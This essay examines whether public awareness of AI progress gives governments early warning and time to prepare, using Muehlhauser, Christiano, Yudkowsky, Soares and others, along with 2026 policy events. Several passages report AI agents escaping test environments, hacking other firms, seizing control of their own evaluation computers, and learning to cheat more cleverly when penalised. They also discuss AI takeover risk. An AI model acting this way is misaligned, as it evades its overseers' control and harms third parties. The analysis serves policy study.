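# Public awareness of AI progress and how well governments prepare for AI threats

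## The question and the argument behind it

Much of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) happens in public. Companies announce new models at launch events, researchers publish scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), robot makers post videos of their machines, and news outlets report on these developments. Governments can follow this progress along with everyone else, but AI policy researchers disagree about how much that will help them prepare for AI's dangers.

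The answer depends partly on *lead time*, the interval between a visible signal and the arrival of the threat it points to. A *visible signal* is a publicly known advance or incident from which an outsider could infer that a more serious capability is coming. Governments need a long lead time because hiring people who can test an AI model, replacing old computer systems in hospitals or passing a law can each take years. But acting early is risky too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts before the evidence is in may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave its citizens unprotected.

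### Awareness, warning and preparation

People who say that governments "can see it coming" often conflate four things, though each can occur without the next. *Public awareness* is what ordinary citizens know and believe about AI progress, and *policymaker awareness* is what ministers, legislators and officials know and believe about it. An *early warning* is a visible signal that the people who have to respond receive and understand in time to respond usefully. *Preparation*, as opposed to reaction, is action taken before a harm occurs that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

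In the United States, the public seems to be more aware of AI progress than policymakers are. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used an AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. It found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and only about 20 members who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The post calls its scores noisy, and a member who says nothing in public may still know a lot. But Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff who come to an outside expert with no direction except that their boss wants to do something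 on AI. Using AI every day doesn't close the gap by itself. Six in ten of the policymakers in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) used AI at least once a day, but most often for background research, writing and brainstorming, which don't require them to know what the next model will be able to do.

In September 2026, British policymakers were aware of AI progress but lacked early warning of what new models could do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests *frontier models*, the most capable models in existence at a given time, before their release, which gives ministers that warning. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that President Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, that month not to share their latest models with the British testers until American labs had done their own testing. Ministers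 knew no less about AI than they had in August, but for a while they could not learn what the newest models could do before release. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that access was restored after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Britain also had early warning but did not prepare enough. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, warned that by 2027 AI could let attackers exploit software flaws faster than ever. The time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack had already fallen to days, and AI could cut it to hours. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* quotes the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, urging organisations to harden their defences at once. Eighteen months later the NCSC's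 annual review concluded, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, that the threat had grown faster than the country's defences. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, told the audience at the review's launch that leaders might one day have to admit they had recognised the danger and still chosen badly. According to techUK, the NCSC had seen no new class of attack that AI made possible. Most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and some used flaws for which a patch already existed, so lack of foresight was hardly the obstacle.

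In October 2026, a month before the review, Narayan called a breach of British defences "likely, if not inevitable" and promised stronger protection. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government had, however, used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to help fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

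In June 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks to three days, and cited AI as the reason, as Satter reported in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026). Later that month the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The deadline is better evidence of preparation than the warning, because meeting it takes staff time week after week, while issuing a statement takes almost no effort.

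### The argument of 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group working on the safety of advanced AI, set out the hopeful case in steps that a reader can check one at a time. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, asked whether "elites", the leading decision-makers in government and business, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without any special effort by people worried about it. He credits the basic structure of the argument to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, while adding that Shulman does not necessarily endorse the details. It has three premises:

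1. Visible signals will probably precede AI.
2. If visible signals precede AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
3. If elites take safety measures, the outcome will be fine.

Muehlhauser gave reasons for each premise. To support the claim about signals, he noted that new ideas often need years of small adjustments before they work, and that performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly risen along smooth curves. He also expected announcements of human-level performance on individual tasks, which shape what people believe, to come faster as AI approaches. He added that outsiders could track how well AI systems improve themselves.

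The claim that elites will respond rests on precedent, self-interest and access to information. Governments acted effectively against the risk of asteroid impact and spend heavily on climate change. A disaster caused by AI would harm the people in charge too, whereas ministers in rich countries may expect to escape the worst effects of climate change. Information also becomes easier to find each decade.

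The last premise is the broadest. It rests on the claims that leaders can find the best experts by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for a Nobel Prize, that the AI designs easiest to build may also be easy to restrain, that early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and that countries can overcome arms races.

Muehlhauser says that the argument is rough and not deductively valid. One difficulty is that doubts multiply along the chain. Write *S* for visible signals, *M* for safety measures and *F* for a fine outcome. Then

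P(*F*) ≥ P(*S*) × P(*M* given *S*) × P(*F* given *S* and *M*).

If each step has a 90% chance, this route has about a 73% chance of leading to a good outcome. At 80% per step, the chance is 51%, and at 70% it is 34%. A person can therefore find every premise likely and still give the route no better than even odds. These numbers are only illustrations, and the overall chance of a good outcome is at least as high as the product, because things might also turn out well without signals or without measures.

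A second difficulty is that "safety measures" could mean a press conference, a voluntary pledge or a binding limit on what companies may release. The premise that elites will respond is easy to believe if the weakest of these counts, but the premise that the outcome will be fine is believable only if the measures are strong and suit the danger. An argument that uses the loose sense in the first premise and the strict sense in the second proves very little. The British announcement of October 2026 is the sort of case that fits the loose sense but not the strict one.

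Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument. He objected that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning, that the chance of AI arriving without visible signals is above 10%, and that the safety measures elites do take will probably be insufficient. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions* (2013), he said his current answer to the question in the first post's title was "probably not". MIRI later commissioned a study of how policymakers had handled earlier threats and published the first results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013).

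### Which threats, and how visible the progress is

The 2013 argument concerned a single event, the creation of human-level AI. Governments in 2026 face several threats, and a signal of one may reveal little about another. *Cyberattack* is the use of AI to find flaws in software and break into computer systems. Alarm about it rose sharply in 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which the company described as extremely adept at finding such flaws (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, 2026). *Biological misuse* is the use of AI to help make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. Their report defines *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.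 The report's evidence stops before December 2025. During 2026, TechRadar reported, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' networks. Those incidents fall far short of the definition, but an outsider could reasonably treat them as signals. *Military use* covers AI in weapons and war planning, and the pressure on rival states to build it hastily. An *economic shock* would be a loss of jobs or wages too fast for workers and welfare systems to absorb. Up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers showed signs of falling in some occupations, such as writing.

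AI progress is hard to miss in late 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Awareness varies widely by country. In Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), 53% of adults in Singapore had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. People mostly see the consumer product. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. People can use a chatbot every day without learning whether the same model could break into a hospital's network.

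### Three views and where they part

The hopeful view is that visible progress gives governments time to prepare. *Elites and AI* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected human-competitive AI to be foreseeable some time in advance, perhaps years. He also expected each hard problem of control to follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, which would let people practise.

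Sceptics answer that governments seldom act on warnings. In the same collection, the cryptographer Wei Dai pictured a last-minute scramble to slow AI down that would probably come too late to matter. The economist James Miller worried that better information would not stop a race between two rival powers. Both might understand that haste could be fatal and still hurry, each fearing the other would get there first.

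Another view is that familiarity with AI makes people *complacent*, meaning that they come to see less danger or take fewer precautions when the evidence does not justify the change. No one in the 2013 collection clearly argues for this view, perhaps because so few people had used anything like a chatbot then. Wide use has not made Americans relaxed about AI so far. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% said that it is developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But officials could stop paying attention even while the public is uneasy, so the poll does not settle whether the view is right.

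Hopeful and sceptical writers disagree about what keeps governments from acting. If the obstacle is ignorance, as the hopeful writers think, clearer signals should bring more preparation, and the countries that follow AI most closely should be the best prepared. If the sceptics are right that the obstacle is cost, rivalry or the lack of anyone responsible for the problem, more signals will have little effect until something goes badly wrong. Writers who fear complacency disagree with both groups, and expect each impressive but harmless advance to make governments slightly less careful. All three groups also have to take a position on lead time, because even a government eager to act gains little from a signal that comes a month before the threat, or from one that only the developer's staff can interpret.

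## The view that visible progress gives governments time to prepare

People who hold the hopeful view expect AI to become dangerous gradually and visibly. They think that weak systems will cause some damage before strong ones can cause much more, that defenders will learn from this damage, and that leaders will act once they see a disaster coming because they would suffer in it too. Much of the thinking behind this view comes from Christiano, whose own forecast has since become pessimistic, and from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

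### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's argument concerns *takeoff*, the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) bases the case for a gradual takeoff on two claims, that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". On this argument, someone will build a weaker system before anyone builds one that could overpower a government, and the weaker system will be useful enough that people put it to work and everybody notices. As a measure of gradual takeoff, Christiano expected the economy to double over some four-year period before it doubled over any single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which any finance ministry would notice.

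According to Christiano, people who expect a sudden takeoff think that something makes weak AI systems far less useful than strong ones. He took the analogy with chimpanzees most seriously. Groups of humans can radically outcompete chimpanzees, and if the last system before AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use and give little warning. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like the ability to do science, whereas developers will select their systems for usefulness all along. He gave a similar reply to the worry that AI would improve itself in a sudden burst, arguing that a worse system would start improving itself earlier and more slowly. He thought the basic argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

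Even if he is right about the curves, a smooth curve can hide an abrupt change in what a system is good for. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61%. Someone tracking only the score per step would see a gain of a few points, even though the model had gone from useless to usable for the job.

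Those numbers are invented, but real results have followed a similar pattern. In a lecture in November 2026, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems could do about 40% of them acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

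A model's abilities can surprise its developers too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its model Mythos. That wording comes from fierce critics of the industry, not from Anthropic. But if Anthropic did not know in advance what its model would be able to do, a ministry reading benchmark scores had little chance of predicting it.

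### Leaders share the danger

What the people in charge said and did in 2026 gives some support to Muehlhauser's point that an AI disaster would harm them too. In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in the same week President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models, and two members of Congress released a draft bill that would require regular outside audits of developers. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

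But the same weekend, OpenAI described how its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Miller's worry about rival powers also applies to companies, because one that slows down alone gives up its advantage and is no safer from its rivals' systems. The reading list in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira) records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attached a caveat about China to his call for a slowdown, and that China rejected the call. Politicians also have selfish interests unrelated to AI. Transformer expected House Democrats to oppose the audit bill partly because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections.

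The risk of theft makes slowing down even harder. Christiano argued in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that security at the leading companies is too weak for them to build a very powerful system and then safely hold it back, because someone would probably steal the system or the methods for building it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) adds that the cautious company would then be level with a thief even less able to handle the model safely, and could no longer risk stopping. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have. Self-interest can lead rivals to slow down, but probably only if they can check on each other and keep their secrets.

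### Small harms teach defenders

Narayanan thinks that many safety proposals make the world more fragile. Keeping dangerous models out of circulation may work for years, but if it ever fails, people will face the full problem without having practised on a smaller one. If weak models spread instead, defenders can build what he calls an "immune system" and strengthen it as the models improve. He argued this in April 2025 in a dialogue in the magazine *Asterisk* with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on preparing for advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*).

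Cotra doubted that defence would keep up, because AI systems with bad goals might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check. She also asked Narayanan whether, if he was wrong, he was counting on a clear warning sign before it was too late. He said he was, and that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that "we weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement".

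He expects one partly because he thinks progress is continuous by default, and that researchers can make it more so by measuring the right things, so that a potential shock appears as a series of steps. One model for this is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems attacked and defended software against each other. It ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated it. Regular contests would show whether attackers were gaining an advantage, which he would take as a reason to consider where to slow down. He also thinks that giving up on continuity leaves policymakers in a very bad position. He said that arguing for costly precautions against a danger nobody can see approaching is structurally the same as arguing for preparations in case aliens land tomorrow.

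Narayanan's answer is sound advice, but it is a little too convenient as a defence of the hopeful view. If a warning fails to come, a defender can always say that the measurement was poor, so a sceptic can never use the missing warning to refute the view. A government caught unprepared would also get no help from learning afterwards that a better test existed. The answer replaces the claim that there will be warning with the weaker claim that there will be warning if somebody looks in the right place in time.

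Cotra pressed Narayanan with a hypothetical case in which the first randomised trial to test the question finds that AI can already guide high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier testing would have shown the danger approaching, and he would rather control other bottlenecks, such as the materials needed for synthesis, than pause AI. But he could accept some version of a pause if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. He and Cotra disagree less about how to respond to a clear warning than about whether one will come in time.

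Cotra worried mainly that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own AI research, so people outside would see little until late. Narayanan considered this unlikely, because he thinks AI has to learn much of what it needs through use in the world. But he agreed that his views would change substantially if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly gaining authority, up to leading teams and moving significant sums of money. OpenAI's account of its research agents partly matches this, because it describes AI doing a great deal of work, though not AI in charge of staff or budgets.

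The summer of 2026 brought the kind of small harm that is supposed to teach governments to prepare. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said that this and similar events had done "very small-scale harms", and that much more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible harm.

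Outsiders found out about the incident slowly, which delayed any lessons defenders could draw from it. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July, that OpenAI disclosed its part only in late July, and that in August the incident turned out to be much worse than the first announcements implied. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive expressing "serious alarm" at evidence of a more sprawling campaign than the company had disclosed, and at reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

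Developers can also draw the wrong lesson. Christiano warns that when companies penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. People would then notice fewer small harms while the danger stayed the same or grew.

### Why a heeded warning looks wrong

Forecasters may also underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming, a tendency that the researcher Stefan Schubert named *sleepwalk bias*. Marx, for example, predicted a bloody revolution, assuming that the ruling classes would not act to avert it.

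Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A *prediction*, in his sense, is what a forecaster would bet on, all things considered, while a *warning* is what the forecaster thinks will happen unless somebody acts. If somebody acts and prevents the disaster, the warning looks like a bad prediction, as happened with the Y2K computer bug and the thinning of the ozone layer. Anyone who judges warnings by how many disasters followed will therefore conclude that the forecasters were alarmists, even though some of their warnings led people to prevent the disasters.

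Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* builds on Schubert's idea and recommends stating forecasts conditionally. Write *D* for disaster and *R* for a serious response. Then

P(*D*) = P(*D* given *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*D* given no *R*) × P(no *R*).

Suppose the risk is 40% without a response and 5% with one, and a response is 80% likely. The overall risk is then 12%. A campaigner who warns of a 40% risk and a forecaster who predicts 12% may agree on all of these probabilities, since the campaigner may be giving the risk without a response. But if officials hear "12%", relax, and become only 30% likely to respond, the overall risk rises to about 30%.

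Schubert himself warned that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones do. He claimed that forecasters expect people to sleepwalk into disasters more often than people actually do, and he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this bias. He added that people who study existential risk have thought a great deal about these questions and may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He had no representative sample of past warnings, and examples such as Y2K are easy to choose after the fact. The bias is a reason to lower a pessimistic estimate somewhat, but the size of the correction is unknown.

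Better forecasting tools may eventually help governments prepare. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and those are the questions governments most need answered when deciding whether to act.

### Gradual progress with little warning

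On 9 November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them, even President Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds because he expected developers not to go at full speed, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stressed that he had not derived these figures from a model and that any number he gives is a subjective opinion.

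Two months earlier, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In mid-November he told Patel that the one-year figure looked more like 10% than 1%. He changed his mind partly because of October's run of AI results in mathematics, which he argued surpassed the previous decade's. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he called the run "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning.

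Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. His new forecast mostly reflects a change of mind about speed. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Christiano says he is happy with many of his old predictions, and that his most obvious error was expecting far slower progress.

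Even if each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, governments will have little time to prepare if developers build them in quick succession. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The whole sequence would fit inside one US presidential term, even though it contains no sudden jumps.

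The argument for a gradual takeoff also gives a reason to expect faster progress, because useful weak systems attract investment and eventually speed up research. The products that alert a government to more powerful AI therefore also bring it closer. A section of Christiano's 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In his September statement, Christiano wrote that once AI can do all the work of AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the whole period since the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, appeared nearly a decade ago. Weaker versions would still come first, but perhaps only weeks earlier, and possibly only inside the company that made them. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

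His old argument has held up better than his old measure, which was how fast the world economy doubles. He now gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. The world economy has come nowhere near doubling since 2022. If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027, it would probably come before any four-year doubling, so finance ministries would not have seen the growth figures that were supposed to alert them.

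## The view that governments seldom act on warnings

Sceptics doubt that governments would use lead time well even if they had plenty. Some blame embarrassment, since nobody wants to be the first to look frightened. Others point to how little governments did about dangerous laboratory research after Covid. Still others expect governments to respond to a shock, but in the wrong way.

### The smoke-filled room

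The embarrassment argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who opened a 2017 essay with a psychology experiment. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire, then let what looked like white smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If company made no difference, at least one student would report the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and the other five sat there even when the smoke made them cough.

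Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were also trying to look calm. In a reply to his essay, Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, that people are less likely to think the smoke is dangerous when those around them seem relaxed. The difference matters for policy because officials who are alarmed but ashamed to show it need permission to act, whereas those who take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong still need to be persuaded of the danger.

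Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to people sitting in a room that may be on fire. He thought people leave a burning building less because they learn there may be a fire than because they know everyone else has heard the alarm too, so nobody will look silly for leaving. A *fire alarm* for AI would be a signal after which everyone knows that everyone else accepts the danger, and he predicted that no such signal would come before AGI.

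One reason is that people can always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky thought, people mostly learned that chess was easier than it had seemed. Experts also judge how far off a technology is by how hard their own work feels, and that feeling hardly changes until the end. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence was not based on a worked-out forecast. A government that relies on such experts to tell it when to act will wait until they think AGI is close.

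Grace agreed with about half of the essay but denied that people need an alarm. Real fire alarms often don't get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, but people who were with passive actors still stayed put. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go.

She argues that societies usually become cautious gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each person who speaks up makes it less awkward for the next. Shame slows this process but doesn't stop it. She knew of no single alarm that prompted action on the ozone layer or on recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms). In the case of recombinant DNA, a few worried scientists started a debate that led to a conference at Asilomar in California.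 The precautions from that period have lasted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, introduced guidelines on such work nearly 50 years ago, and NIH (2026) did not propose a replacement until August.

Grace picked cases she happened to know about, and she admits that the gradual process is not obviously up to the challenge of AI. It also takes years, and if Christiano's latest forecasts are right, there may not be many years left. Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Somebody has to install the device and write the rule that everyone leaves when it rings. Nobody looks scared for writing such a rule long before an emergency, or for obeying it. A government could do the same for AI by deciding now what it will require if a model passes a particular test, such as one of hacking ability.

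Events since 2022 count against Yudkowsky in some respects. He assumed that a machine would seem smart in conversation only once AGI itself arrived, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and governments have had four years since then to act. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people thought its release had some characteristics of an alarm, because it made the public more aware of AI, and a significant increase in attention to AI safety followed. Voicing alarm has also become much less embarrassing. OpenAI's chief scientist has asked for a slowdown and the heads of the Five Eyes agencies have talked of months, so a minister who repeats them risks little ridicule. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so if AGI arrives in 2027, he can say he meant this period. As he predicted, no sign so far has settled the argument,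 and most members of Congress have yet to say publicly that they take AGI seriously.

Embarrassment has declined, but so far mostly statements, voluntary testing and faster patching have followed. This suggests that something else is the main obstacle to government action. A government that restrains its AI companies may give up growth, and perhaps a lead over a rival. The smoke experiment could not have detected the effect of such losses, because the students lost nothing by leaving the room.

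The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's view would be an event short of AGI that led governments to stop disagreeing about the danger and act within months. If concern kept rising for years while precautions did not change, that would cast serious doubt on Grace's account.

### Gain-of-function research after Covid

Many people who expect no fire alarm still hope for a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2022 and posts online as So8res, doubts that even this would help. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) treats the pandemic as a practice run for AI.

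Soares's test case is *gain-of-function research*, which gives a virus or other pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. Covid had shown everyone what a new virus can do, killing tens of millions of people and costing trillions of dollars. His argument does not depend on where the virus came from, which scientists dispute. Governments often funded the research themselves, and Soares thought the only people who wanted it were a handful of scientists who found it cool and possibly useful. If governments could not agree to ban that, he reasoned, they would not agree to restrain AI, where enormous commercial interests oppose restraint and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to improve policy on biological risk. By October 2022, he wrote, they had been able to do "approximately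 nothing".

He also relied on what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure, the idea that a government that has just failed badly will probably fail again. A government competent enough to correct course after a disaster would usually have been competent enough to avoid it.

Several readers thought that Soares drew too much from one example. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can bungle one task and still manage a harder one. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was such a task, because states have far stronger reasons to want a bomb than to want gain-of-function experiments. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others and could pressure smaller states, and no one has comparable leverage over the leading AI powers. A third commenter recalled that the philosopher Anders Sandberg had summed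 up research on past bans by saying that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. If that is right, AI will be harder to ban, because many people want it.

Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, hoped that a warning shot would change what AI companies do, not what governments do. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown, two months after the company's agents had broken into other firms' networks. That fits their hope, though nothing shows that the break-ins prompted his call.

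In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, a reader asked Soares whether he would think more highly of warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. No such restriction came within the year, but the United States has since gone much further toward restricting such research than his post would have led readers to expect.

In 2024 the White House widened the range of experiments that need special review. UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, which carries a report from the journal *Science*, says that Covid spurred the change, but that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal many scientists had feared. In May 2025, just as the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the rules with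 stricter ones.

The resulting policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for work on a biological agent that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. These outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and re-creating an extinct agent. Projects that might fall under the ban go to an independent review body first. Researchers who break the rules, or who fail to notice and report that their work has come under the ban, can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

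It is hard to tell how strict the policy will be in practice. According to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the government planned to put it into effect in mid-November 2026. The policy document gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, and the later deadline would fall in January 2027. The suspensions of 2025 continue until the guidance and the review body are in place. There are 40, about half on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd place to start if the aim is to prevent a pandemic.

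Covid helped bring about these rules, but even people who wanted tighter ones are unsure about them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. CIDRAP News quotes a statement from the American Society for Microbiology warning that shutting down several of the categories would impede the country's ability to respond to future outbreaks.

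"Approximately nothing" is therefore no longer a fair description, but this doesn't settle whether Soares was wrong about AI. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the detailed policy more than six. That pace would be useless against a technology that changes every few months. The document also only encourages other countries to follow. Most importantly, the government acted by withdrawing its own money, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so the government largely can't restrain it by withdrawing funding.

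The policy also exempts purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Under the policy, a group of officials is to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

Soares's position would look much weaker if a government, within a year of an AI incident, imposed binding limits on something its own companies found profitable. An agreement between rival states on such limits would weaken it even more.

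### Action of the wrong kind

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht addresses people in AI policy who concede that their proposals have no chance today but count on some alarming event to change that. Leicht's example is France, which did respond to the warnings of the 1930s. As German rhetoric grew more threatening, the French sped up work on the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, but in 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes.

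He thinks such people have not looked closely at how the event would unfold. Investigators may not trace a harm to AI until the public has stopped paying attention. A cyberattack that AI made possible will look at first like the work of an unusually skilled criminal gang, and the natural response is to tighten network security without changing the models. *Near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck, seldom make national headlines. One of his examples is an AI agent that orders a pathogen from sellers who grow cautious at the last moment. If safeguards stop amateurs but not determined groups, the public will see none of the small harms that might have served as a warning, and the first visible attack may be very large.

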